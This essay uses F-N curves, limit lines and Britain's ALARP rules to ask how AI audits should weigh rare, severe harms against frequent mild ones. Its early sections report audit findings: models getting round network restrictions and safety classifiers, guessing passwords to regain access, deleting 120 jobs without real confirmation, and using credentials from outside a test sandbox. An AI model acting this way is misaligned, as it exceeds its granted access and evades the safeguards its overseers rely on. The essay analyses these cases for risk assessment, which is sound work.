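# F-N curves, ALARP and irreversibility as models for weighing rare severe AI harms

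## Two models with the same expected harm

Safety regulators, above all in Britain and the Netherlands, use more than the average number of deaths to judge the risk of accidents that are very unlikely but would kill many people at once. They use F-N curves, which show how often an activity causes accidents that kill N or more people. They also use ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires operators to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Where a loss could never be undone, some regulators also take precautions before they know how likely it is.

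AI developers now face a similar decision. When they examine a model before release, some of the behaviour that worries them most is also the rarest. They have to decide how much a rare, severe fault counts against the model compared with a mild fault that occurs every day.

### What an alignment audit finds

An alignment audit checks an AI model before release for behaviour contrary to what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a large language model, describes a long one. The auditors looked for hidden goals, willingness to help with misuse, deception of users, attempts to undermine safeguards and concealment of dangerous abilities, among other things. In their broadest test, which was automated, an investigator model put Opus 5 through about 3,200 sessions based on some 1,600 scenario descriptions, and a judge model scored each session on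 several dozen dimensions. The auditors also monitored use of Opus 5 inside the company, automatically reviewed roughly 1.5 million training episodes, and probed Opus 5's internal computations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a comparable mix of fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

A complete finding includes a behaviour, its rate and its severity. For example, monitoring of internal use found Opus 5 trying to get round network restrictions or safety classifiers (programs that block risky actions) in under 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is one output of the model. Anthropic describes the severity through cases and gives no number for it. In a still rarer kind of case, an intermediate version of the model accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common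 passwords. In one automated session, the model read a reminder that it needed the user's confirmation before deleting data, treated an earlier request as sufficient confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs.

Frequency and severity are often hard to separate. The judge's scores run up to 10, and a lower score can mean that a behaviour was rarer or milder. Anthropic averages the scores over all sessions and warns that they are useful mainly for comparing one model with another. The average can be the same for a model that often misbehaves slightly and one that rarely misbehaves but does so severely. Because the scale stops at 10, it also can't count one event ten thousand times as much as another.

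All this material has to end in one audit verdict, because the decision it serves is usually a yes or a no. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that much of the risk from advanced AI could stem from a small number of such decisions, such as whether to release a model. For Opus 5, the verdict was that overall alignment risk was "very low". An auditor can report separate findings instead, but whoever decides on release must still weigh them against each other. For example, when Anthropic tested its own and another developer's models in 2025, it was not acutely concerned about worst cases such as high-stakes sabotage, but for every model except one it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

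Outsiders mostly cannot see how Anthropic turns its many findings into one verdict. Late in 2026 the company tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Anthropic's overall verdict was "low" for all three. That is not necessarily a mistake, since a test that strongly encourages escape doesn't measure how often a model escapes in ordinary use. But a roughly sevenfold difference in one rate didn't change the verdict, and a reader cannot tell how large a difference would have changed it. The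 blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for its risk ratings and then goes by "vibes", though he adds that the decisions are mostly good.

### Expected harm, frequency and exposure

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible harmful events, of frequency times severity:

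expected harm = Σ (frequency × severity)

Frequency is the number of events per year, so unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels*, a teaching text, draws the same distinction for the vertical axis of an F-N curve. For rare events, the two are nearly equal. If events occur independently with a frequency of 0.01 a year, the probability of at least one in a given year is 0.00995. At a frequency of one a year, that probability is only about 63%, because some years have two or three events and others have none.

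An audit measures a rate per session or per completion. To convert that rate to a yearly frequency, we multiply it by the exposure, which is the number of occasions a year on which the deployed model could misbehave. A rate of 0.01% over 10 million occasions gives 1,000 events. The exposure depends on how many people use the model and what they let it do, so the same audit finding can imply very different yearly harm for a research prototype and a popular product.

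Accident regulators also distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular person. Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. (Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), a consultancy's guide, calls it "group risk" and defines both for any given level of harm, not only death.) Suppose 10,000 people live around each of two chemical plants. Accidents at the first kill one resident every ten years on average, while the second has an accident that kills 1,000 residents once every 10,000 years on average. Both plants cause 0.1 expected deaths a year. If the danger is spread evenly, every resident of either place has the same individual risk, one in 100,000 a year, so someone who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer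 either place. Only the societal risk differs, because fatal accidents at the second plant are rarer but kill far more people.

### Models A and B

The same construction works for AI models. Suppose models A and B each have 10 million sessions a year. Model A causes 1 unit of harm in one session in 1,000, and model B causes 10,000 units in one session in 10 million. One unit might be an afternoon's work that a user loses because the model deleted a file without asking. A loss of 10,000 units might then be the records of a whole company.

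| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 million sessions a year | 10 million sessions a year |
| Rate per session | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Severity of one event | 1 unit | 10,000 units |
| Frequency | 10,000 events a year | 1 event a year |
| Expected harm | 10,000 units a year | 10,000 units a year |
| Chance of a year without an incident | practically zero | about 37% |

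The last line follows from the rate. Each session with B goes well with probability 1 − 1/10,000,000, so if the sessions are independent, all 10 million go well with probability

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

B also has about a 37% chance of exactly one incident in the year, and about a 26% chance of two or more. Its yearly harm is therefore 0, 10,000 or 20,000 units, and so on. A's yearly harm varies little, and would be between 9,800 and 10,200 units in about 95 years out of 100.

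After a year in use, there is a better than one-in-three chance that B has caused no incidents, while A will have caused about 10,000. Someone who compares incident counts will think B is the better model, but someone who compares each model's worst incident will usually think B is worse. Over ten years, B's chance of a clean record falls to about 1 in 22,000 and each model's expected harm is 100,000 units, but B's total is still far less predictable than A's.

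The example assumes that harms add up on one scale, that the two models are equally useful, and that someone knows both rates, although an audit of a few thousand sessions could not measure a rate of one in ten million. It also assumes that sessions are independent. Copies of one model share their faults, so real incidents might cluster, leaving more years without incidents but more harm in the others, for the same expected harm. The example makes these simplifications so that any preference between A and B must come from something other than usefulness or expected harm.

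Real verdicts already run into the contrast, if not in so pure a form. hugobowne, in *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports two judgments that the company made about that model together. It was the best-aligned model the company had released, by a significant margin, and it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. It acted badly less often than its predecessors, but it was more capable, so it could do more harm when it did. The rate had gone down and the severity up, as in a step from A towards B. (Nobody claimed that the product had stayed the same.)

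### The question for a verdict

May an auditor rank model B as worse than model A when both have the same expected harm, and if so, on what grounds?

There are four possible reasons to consider B worse than A. The size of a single event might matter in itself, so that 10,000 units of harm in one event are worse than 10,000 separate harms of one unit. B's harm might be irreversible, while people can repair or compensate for most of A's. The rate of B's behaviour might be much more uncertain than A's, so that "one in ten million" is a guess with a large chance of being too low. And B's act might reveal something about the model, such as a goal of its own that could appear elsewhere in other ways.

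Developers already appeal to some of these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states several of its main claims in terms of "expected harm" but argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the assessment at "low". In the audit of Opus 5, Anthropic also considered what an act reveals, noting that the model had got round restrictions to finish the user's task rather than to pursue an independent goal.

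The four may not be reasons to go beyond expected harm, since each might only show that someone has miscalculated it. If B's rate could easily be ten times the estimate but not much lower than it, the average over the possibilities is higher than one in ten million, and B does more expected harm than A. If a large loss sets off further losses, B's severity is higher than 10,000 units. In both cases the remedy is a better estimate, and with that estimate the two models no longer have the same expected harm.

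Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is how large the expected harm is, which has to be estimated. The second is whether large or irreversible harms deserve weight beyond that estimate, which is at least partly a question of values. The third is whether the auditor or the person who decides on release should apply such a weight. If the auditor marks B down for the size of its event without saying so, and the decision-maker takes the verdict for a plain estimate and marks B down again, the same consideration is counted twice.

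### Why accident regulation is a place to look

Regulators of dangerous industries have faced this choice for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite scholarly work on acceptable risk from as early as 1969, and they list nuclear, maritime, aviation and space regulators that require or recommend numerical limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. This limit pairs a likelihood with a particular severity. Koessler and colleagues find that risk thresholds (stated limits on the likelihood and severity of accepted harm) more often consist of several such pairs than of a single value such as an average. A and B must both pass or both fail a limit on expected harm, but A can pass and B fail if there is a separate limit for very large events.

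A and B raise much the same question for an audit that Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), addressed for nuclear reactors in the 1980s. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of "individual and social risk". HSE (1988), published in response, covered comparisons between risks, the use of cost-benefit analysis in nuclear safety and the societal risk of some non-nuclear hazards.

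Regulators have treated large accidents separately, but this does not prove that they were right to do so. Charles Sturt University explains the extra concern by saying that people accept individual harms every day as a fact of life, while many victims at once make news. This describes a reaction, and an auditor would want to know whether it is justified. The parallel with industrial accidents is also weaker for one of the four grounds. Size, irreversibility and uncertainty all have close counterparts in a chemical plant. The fourth ground, that a harm may reveal the model's goals, has only a loose counterpart, because an accident at a plant can reveal careless management but the equipment has no goals.

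## How an F-N curve is drawn and judged against a limit line

An F-N curve plots the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, of accidents with at least that many deaths on the vertical axis. At N = 10, for example, F includes accidents with 10, 11 or 500 deaths. The curve therefore never rises as N grows.

### From a list of accidents to a curve

Safety analysts usually start from a list of scenarios: accidents that they think could happen, each with an estimated frequency and number of deaths. Suppose the list for a chemical plant has these four entries, with made-up figures:

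| Scenario | Deaths (N) | Frequency a year | F(N), frequency of N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud reaches the town | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Tank explodes | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| Warehouse burns | 3 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Hose leaks during unloading | 1 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

To get the last column, the analyst sorts the scenarios from most deaths to fewest and adds up the frequencies from the top down. Only the toxic cloud kills 100 people, so F(100) is 0.0002 a year. The toxic cloud and the explosion both kill at least 10, so F(10) is 0.0002 + 0.0008 = 0.001 a year. F(1) is the combined frequency of all fatal accidents, 0.014 a year, or about one every 71 years.

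On the graph, these numbers form a staircase. F is 0.014 at N = 1, 0.004 at N = 2 and 3, 0.001 from 4 to 10, 0.0002 from 11 to 100, and zero above 100. Both axes are logarithmic, so each factor of ten takes up the same distance. On linear axes, the step for the toxic cloud would be a seventieth as high as the top step and hard to tell from zero.

If an analyst instead plotted each scenario as a separate point, the graph would depend on how finely the analyst divided the accidents. Splitting the explosion into one by day and one by night, each with a frequency of 0.0004, would put both points lower on the graph, although the plant would be no safer and F(10) would still be 0.001. Risk matrices, which are grids that rate each event by its likelihood and severity, generally have the same problem. *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online textbook from Delft University of Technology, notes that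 they usually leave out the cumulative effect of several possible events.

Curves can also be drawn from records of past accidents, with frequency calculated as the number of accidents divided by the years of observation. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses records from 1967 to 2001 to compare railway accidents with those on the roads and in the air. Records include only accidents that have already happened, so for a plant that has never had a disaster, the right-hand end of the curve has to come from scenarios.

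Adding up F(N) over every value of N gives the expected deaths per year. This works because an accident with 10 deaths is part of F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(10), so the sum includes its frequency ten times, once for each death. For the plant:

0.014 + (2 × 0.004) + (7 × 0.001) + (90 × 0.0002) = 0.047 deaths a year

Multiplying each scenario's frequency by its deaths gives the same answer:

(1 × 0.01) + (3 × 0.003) + (10 × 0.0008) + (100 × 0.0002) = 0.047 deaths a year

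TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, another chapter of the textbook, describes this expected value as the area under the curve. That holds on ordinary axes, but on logarithmic axes readers misjudge the area by eye, because the stretch from 10 to 100 deaths is as wide as the stretch from 1 to 10 but contains about ten times as many values of N. In the example, the lowest step of the staircase contributes 0.018 of the 0.047, more than any other step.

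### The limit line

The curve describes a risk without judging it. To judge it, a regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the curve to stay on or below it. The usual formula is

F = C / N^α

where C is the frequency that the line allows at one death and α sets how steeply the line falls. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − α log N, so on logarithmic axes the line is straight and has a slope of −α.

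In *How safe is safe enough?*, a dissertation on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) adds that a regulator can cut off the limit line horizontally, to limit how often accidents of any size happen, or vertically, to limit the size of even very rare accidents. He says limit lines usually have slopes between −1 and −2.

If the limit line has a slope of −1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. TU Delft's textbook calls this slope "risk neutral" because frequency and deaths have equal weight. In its example of an F-N curve, one accident kills 10 people with a probability of 1 in 100 a year and another kills 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so each contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year. With a slope of −2, an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The textbook calls this "risk averse", but "scale averse" is more exact, since a single accident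 with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 accidents with one death each.

Whether the chemical plant passes can depend on the slope of the limit line. Suppose the regulator allows fatal accidents at a rate of 0.02 a year, so C = 0.02. We only need to check the right-hand end of each step on the curve, because the limit line keeps falling while the step stays level.

| N | The plant's F(N) | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 2 |
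|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0067 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

With α = 1 the plant passes, though its curve touches the limit line at 100 deaths. With α = 2 it fails at 3, 10 and 100 deaths, and at 100 deaths its frequency is a hundred times the limit. For the plant to pass, the operator would have to make the toxic cloud a hundred times rarer, or change the plant so that a leak reaches fewer people.

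The two slopes also differ in how they distribute expected deaths between small and large accidents. Imagine an industry whose curve lies exactly on the line, with accidents of every size. Accidents with exactly N deaths then have a frequency of F(N) − F(N+1). Multiplying that by N and adding up over a range of sizes gives the expected deaths from accidents in that range, here as multiples of C:

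| Deaths per accident | Expected deaths a year, α = 1 | Expected deaths a year, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 1.93 C | 1.45 C |
| 10 to 99 | 2.26 C | 0.18 C |
| 100 to 999 | 2.30 C | 0.018 C |

With α = 1, each tenfold increase in the size of the largest possible accident adds about 2.3 C (the natural logarithm of 10, times C) to total expected deaths. The total has no upper bound unless there is a largest possible accident. A neutral line therefore allows an industry that could kill 100,000 people at once more expected deaths than one that could kill at most 100, so it is not equivalent to a limit on expected deaths. With α = 2, the total never exceeds about 1.64 C, and accidents with fewer than ten deaths account for 88% of it. Large accidents contribute very little because they must be so rare to stay within the line.

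### Models A and B on the graph

TU Delft notes that the horizontal axis can in principle show any measurable quantity, not just deaths, and that a graph of financial damage is called an "FD curve". For the two AI models, N can therefore stand for units of harm.

Model A has 10,000 small events a year, so its curve is a single point at N = 1 and F = 10,000. Model B has one large event a year, so its curve is level at F = 1 from N = 1 to N = 10,000. Adding up F(N) gives 10,000 for both. A's point and the right-hand end of B's curve both lie on the line F = 10,000/N, which has a slope of −1. A regulator who used that line would pass both models, with no margin for either.

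Now suppose the regulator keeps A exactly at the limit but makes the line steeper. At N = 10,000, a line through A with a slope of −2 has a height of

10,000 / 10,000² = 0.0001 a year

so it allows an event of B's size only once in 10,000 years. B has one every year, which is 10,000 times too often. Slopes in between give results in between:

| Slope of the line through A | Allowed frequency of a 10,000-unit event | B's frequency as a multiple of the limit |
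|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 a year | 1 |
| −1.1 | 0.4 a year | 2.5 |
| −1.5 | 1 in 100 years | 100 |
| −2 | 1 in 10,000 years | 10,000 |

In general, B exceeds the limit by a factor of 10,000^(α−1) when the limit line has a slope of −α. The two severities are so far apart that changing the slope from −1 to −1.1 puts B at two and a half times its limit.

Raising or lowering the line changes how much harm the regulator accepts overall, but not how much rarer B's events must be than A's, which depends only on the slope. If the regulator raised the line with slope −2 until B just passed, C would be 100 million, and A could cause 10,000 times as many incidents as it does before reaching the limit. If it lowered the line instead, both models would fail.

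Better testing could improve the estimates of how often each model causes harm and how much damage it does, but it could not determine the right value of α, because α expresses how much worse the regulator considers one large loss than many small ones. When A passes and B fails although their expected harm is equal, the different results are due entirely to the regulator's choice of α.

### Farmer's line

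The best-known early limit line came from the nuclear industry. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, proposed it in 1967 as a way to decide which reactor designs to allow and where to build them. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), Farmer thought it arbitrary to judge a reactor design by whether it could withstand a few chosen accidents. He wanted to consider a whole range of accidents, each with its probability and consequences.

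Farmer's graph plotted releases of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that can escape in a reactor accident, rather than deaths. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) describes one axis as showing the radioactivity released, in curies, and the other as showing the average number of years between such releases. Farmer first illustrated the idea with a neutral line, on which a release ten times larger had to be ten times rarer. The line he proposed was steeper, with a slope of about −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be roughly 30 times rarer. Wellock explains that Farmer made the line steeper because he believed the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones.

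The steeper slope may not have lasted long. In a comment on *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a blog post by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an engineer recalls persuading Farmer, through intermediaries, to change the slope from −3/2 to −1. This is one person's recollection decades later, but it suggests that the slope was negotiable even then.

Farmer's slope is also hard to compare with the slopes of modern F-N limits. Okrent (1975), in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, pointed out that Farmer's line limited the frequency of each accident sequence, or chain of failures, rather than their combined frequency. If a hundred sequences led to the same release and each fell just below the line, the release would happen almost a hundred times as often as the line seemed to allow. Farmer had estimated the overall risk by assuming that only a few sequences would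 come near the line.

Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) argued that Farmer's lines are probability densities, giving the probability for each small interval of release, so the area under them is proportional to probability, not expected harm. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warned against confusing such boundary lines with densities. If the line is a density per curie, a slope of −1.5 becomes −0.5, flatter than neutral, once the frequencies are added up as in an F-N curve. If it limits single sequences, it implies no cumulative slope until someone specifies the number of sequences. Anyone who cites Farmer as a precedent for scale aversion can therefore appeal to his stated reason, but not to the number −1.5 alone.

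### Attempts to find the slope

Momal surveyed 37 nuclear professionals who had attended talks at IRSN, a French nuclear safety institute, to find out what slope they would choose. The questionnaire asked by what factor one would have to reduce the probability of an accident to divide its risk by 2, 3, 5 or 10. Someone who answers with the same factor as the reduction in risk is neutral, while someone who squares it favours a slope of −2. Momal's formula converted the answers into slopes ranging from −1 to steeper than −6, and they were generally steeper for a massive release of radioactivity than for a smaller one. But many respondents found the questions extremely difficult and treated them as a test with a correct answer, often applying a simple formula. The survey gave little reason to prefer one slope over another.

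Another approach is to look at risks that society already accepts. TU Delft describes how engineers designing petrochemical storage tanks on soft ground in Tokyo Bay plotted the project's risk beside those of other engineering works around the world. An "acceptable" line on such a graph can then be used to approve new projects. This ties the line to real decisions, but it assumes that the existing projects are safe enough. People might have accepted them because they didn't know the risk, or because the benefits were unusually large.

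### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, made graphs of frequency against deaths famous in the United States. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. No American commercial plant had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactive material, so his team had no records from which to draw the curve and used fault trees instead. These diagrams trace how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies could combine into a disaster, and the team calculated the probability of the disaster from the probabilities of the individual failures.

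The study then plotted the estimated risk from 100 nuclear plants next to the risks from fires, explosions, dam failures, air crashes and natural disasters. It found that the non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The graphs included only deaths soon after an accident, because comparable figures for later deaths from the other hazards did not exist. They left out deaths from cancers that might appear years after a release of radioactivity, and counting those deaths in N would have moved the nuclear curve.

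The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, but a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis found some of the calculations "indefensible" and said the summary had ignored their uncertainty. In 1979 the NRC partly rejected the study. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later restored much of its reputation, because the study had identified operator error and small coolant leaks as important causes of a meltdown.

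An earlier dispute that Wellock recounts had already shown how widely estimates of rare failures could differ. General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. If an F-N curve contains an error that large, changing the slope of the limit line cannot correct it.

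The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the study with bringing into risk analysis the now standard technical sense of "risk" as a statistical expectation, such as the expected number of deaths. The study's graphs showed more than that average because they separated rare large accidents from frequent small ones. The graphs had no limit line. Rasmussen's team did not judge whether the nuclear risk was acceptable and wrote that "a broader segment of society" should decide.

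## The British criteria: limits of tolerability and ALARP

Rasmussen's team left it to society to decide whether the nuclear risk was acceptable. In Britain, HSE tried to express such decisions in numbers, first for nuclear power, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), and later for all the industries it regulates, in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

### Three regions of risk

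HSE sorts risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, it will not allow an activity, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for the activity to continue. In the broadly acceptable region, risks are about as small as those that people ignore in daily life, and HSE does not usually ask operators to reduce them further. In the tolerable region between these two, people put up with risks for benefits such as jobs or electricity, but they expect the operator to assess the risks properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable and review them from time to time.

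For an individual's yearly risk of death, HSE puts the boundaries here:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, accidents at work killed about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming and forestry and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. The lower boundary of one in a million is about one ten-thousandth of the risk of dying from any cause, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

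The regions also differ in their ethical basis. In the unacceptable region, HSE relies on equity, the view that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If a worker's risk is 1 in 500 a year, the employer cannot justify it by how much customers value the product. In the tolerable and broadly acceptable regions, HSE relies mainly on utility, comparing the benefit of a safety measure with its cost. In all three regions, it also draws on a technology-based standard, which holds that employers should use state-of-the-art controls.

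HSE combines these approaches because each has faults when used alone. Rules based only on equity can start from unrealistic worst cases and overstate the risk. A rule that always demanded the latest technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as factories that make medicines. A pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper bound on risk, whereas HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. That view would rule out some risks even when their expected harm is small, but HSE's numerical limits do not apply it, since even its criterion for large accidents allows any number of deaths if the accident is rare enough.

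### The 50-death criterion and Canvey Island

The limits on individual risk do not distinguish between the two chemical plants in the first section. Every resident near either plant has a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, well inside the tolerable region, although one plant kills a single resident every ten years and the other kills 1,000 once in 10,000 years. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. It regards the risk as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

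This criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all of one company's chemical units on a site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It does not limit the total risk for the country. If 1,400 sites were each exactly at the limit, Britain could expect an accident with at least 50 deaths about once every three and a half years.

HSE based the criterion on Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people live near large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements to the installations, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The criterion therefore reflects a political decision about one place where homes and industry already stood side by side. The engineers in Tokyo Bay similarly looked to existing projects for an acceptable level of risk. HSE uses different criteria for proposed housing near chemical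 plants, because refusing permission costs much less than altering what already exists. It advises against most significant housing developments where the individual risk of death exceeds 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public.

HSE has drawn two different limits from Canvey. In the 1992 edition of its nuclear document, HSE gave the limit as 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths. In 2001, it gave the same frequency for 50 deaths, again citing Canvey, and did not mention the earlier figure where it set out the new one. On a line with a slope of −1, the later limit is ten times stricter. The decision about Canvey alone therefore cannot explain why the limit is where it is.

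HSE also warns that the criterion is directly applicable only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different hazards, such as floods from a burst dam or crushing in a sports stadium. HSE proposes numerical limits for only a few kinds of risk, such as the risk of death.

When HSE considers public concern, it takes into account more than how many people one accident can kill. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that offer such activities. The past risk of death was low, and regulators normally reserve licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants, but the consultation confirmed that the public wanted the new controls. HSE's explanation is that society expects a very high standard of care from anyone who takes young people on such trips.

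### From one point to a line

A single point does not say what frequency to allow for 10 or 1,000 deaths. HSE extended it in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which cover sites with large quantities of dangerous substances.) HSE assumed that the point lay on a line with a slope of −1, which gives

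F = 0.01 / N

because 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. HSE placed the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower:

| Deaths (N) | Intolerable if N or more deaths occur more often than | Broadly acceptable if N or more deaths occur less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 100 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 50 | once in 5,000 years | once in 500,000 years |
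| 100 | once in 10,000 years | once in a million years |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |

Extending the 50-death criterion to a line can change whether a plant passes. Both chemical plants from the first section meet the criterion as HSE wrote it in 2001, because one never kills more than one person at a time and the other has its disaster only once in 10,000 years. But both exceed the extended line by a factor of ten, the first at N = 1 and the second at N = 1,000. The factor is the same because the line is neutral and the plants have equal expected deaths.

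HSE supports the slope by citing confirmation from its own risk policy unit and noting that past accidents fit F-N curves with a slope of −1. Past accidents can show how frequency falls as the number of deaths rises, but not how much large accidents ought to count. Companies have nevertheless adopted the line. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018), Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues trace its use in industry to HSE's circular and to earlier work by Ball and Floyd. In their experience, a site that prefers its own criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict as HSE's.

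HSE estimated the societal risk around all the sites under the regulations. O'Donnell (2009), *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use*, reports that about 50 out of roughly 1,400 exceeded even the original point. HSE did not close them. Its circular described risks above the line as "uncomfortably high" but told inspectors not to enforce reductions where the only objection was societal risk. Operators were to make cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and larger ones when replacing old equipment. HSE therefore applied its limit on large accidents less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests.

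### Gross disproportion

Below the upper limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until it is ALARP. The legal basis is Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment that interpreted the words "reasonably practicable". The court held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only after showing "a gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made reasonable practicability part of employers' general duties.

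This test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the operator must take the measure unless its costs are grossly out of proportion to its benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

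Most operators never do the calculation. HSE expects them to follow recognised good practice, and assumes that whoever established the practice has already struck the right balance. Calculations matter for complex or new hazards and for large investments. HSE disregards what the operator can afford, because it does not want a poor company to work to a lower standard than a rich one.

To compare deaths with money, HSE uses a "value of preventing a fatality", which was about £1 million in 2001 and £1.65 million in 2008. A value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a particular person's life is priced at £1 million. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would pay £1 million in total and expect one fewer death.

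In the chemical plant example from the previous section, a toxic cloud that would kill 100 people has a frequency of 0.0002 a year, or 1 in 5,000, which puts the plant at the limit of the 50-death criterion. Suppose the operator could install automatic shut-off valves for £3 million. They would last 25 years and cut the cloud's frequency by 90%, or 0.00018 a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
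|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 100 × 0.00018 × 25 | 0.45 |
| Value of preventing them | 0.45 × £1.65 million | £0.74 million |
| Cost per death prevented | £3 million / 0.45 | £6.7 million |
| Cost divided by value | £6.7 million / £1.65 million | about 4 |

For simplicity, this calculation leaves out injuries, property damage and the discounting of future costs and benefits. The valves cost four times what they are worth, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the decision depends on whether a factor of four is grossly disproportionate.

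HSE calls this ratio the proportion factor. In a second circular, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, it told inspectors to demand a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the upper limit. Between the two, inspectors had to use their judgment. The operator of this plant would therefore have to install the valves, even if they cost £7.4 million. If the toxic cloud had been a hundred times rarer, the risk would have been close to broadly acceptable. The same valves would then have prevented only 0.0045 deaths, worth about £7,400, and an operator held to a factor of 2 could have refused to pay more than about £15,000.

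The courts have never defined gross disproportion in figures, so these factors do not come from them. HSE wrote in 1992 that neither regulators nor companies had asked the courts to do so, because both saw the drawbacks of regulating by arbitrary numbers. The estimates in the calculation are also uncertain. HSE's inspectors had to allow for accident frequencies that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the toxic cloud were ten times as likely as the operator thinks, the proportion factor for the valves would be 0.4, meaning they would cost less than the value of the harm they prevent, and if it were a tenth as likely, the factor would be 40. That uncertainty is wider than the range from 1 to 10 within which inspectors were supposed to exercise judgment.

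### Extra weight for large accidents in the decision

The proportion factor rises with the level of risk, whether people die one at a time or together. A plant that often kills one person at a time can be close to the upper limit, and its operator would then face a high factor. The factor reflects scale aversion only when inspectors raise it because many people could die together.

HSE told them to do this. *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance from HSE's solicitors that judgments about gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". In its circular on ALARP decisions, HSE also said it would give more weight to hazards that could cause severe harm, such as a major explosion in a built-up area.

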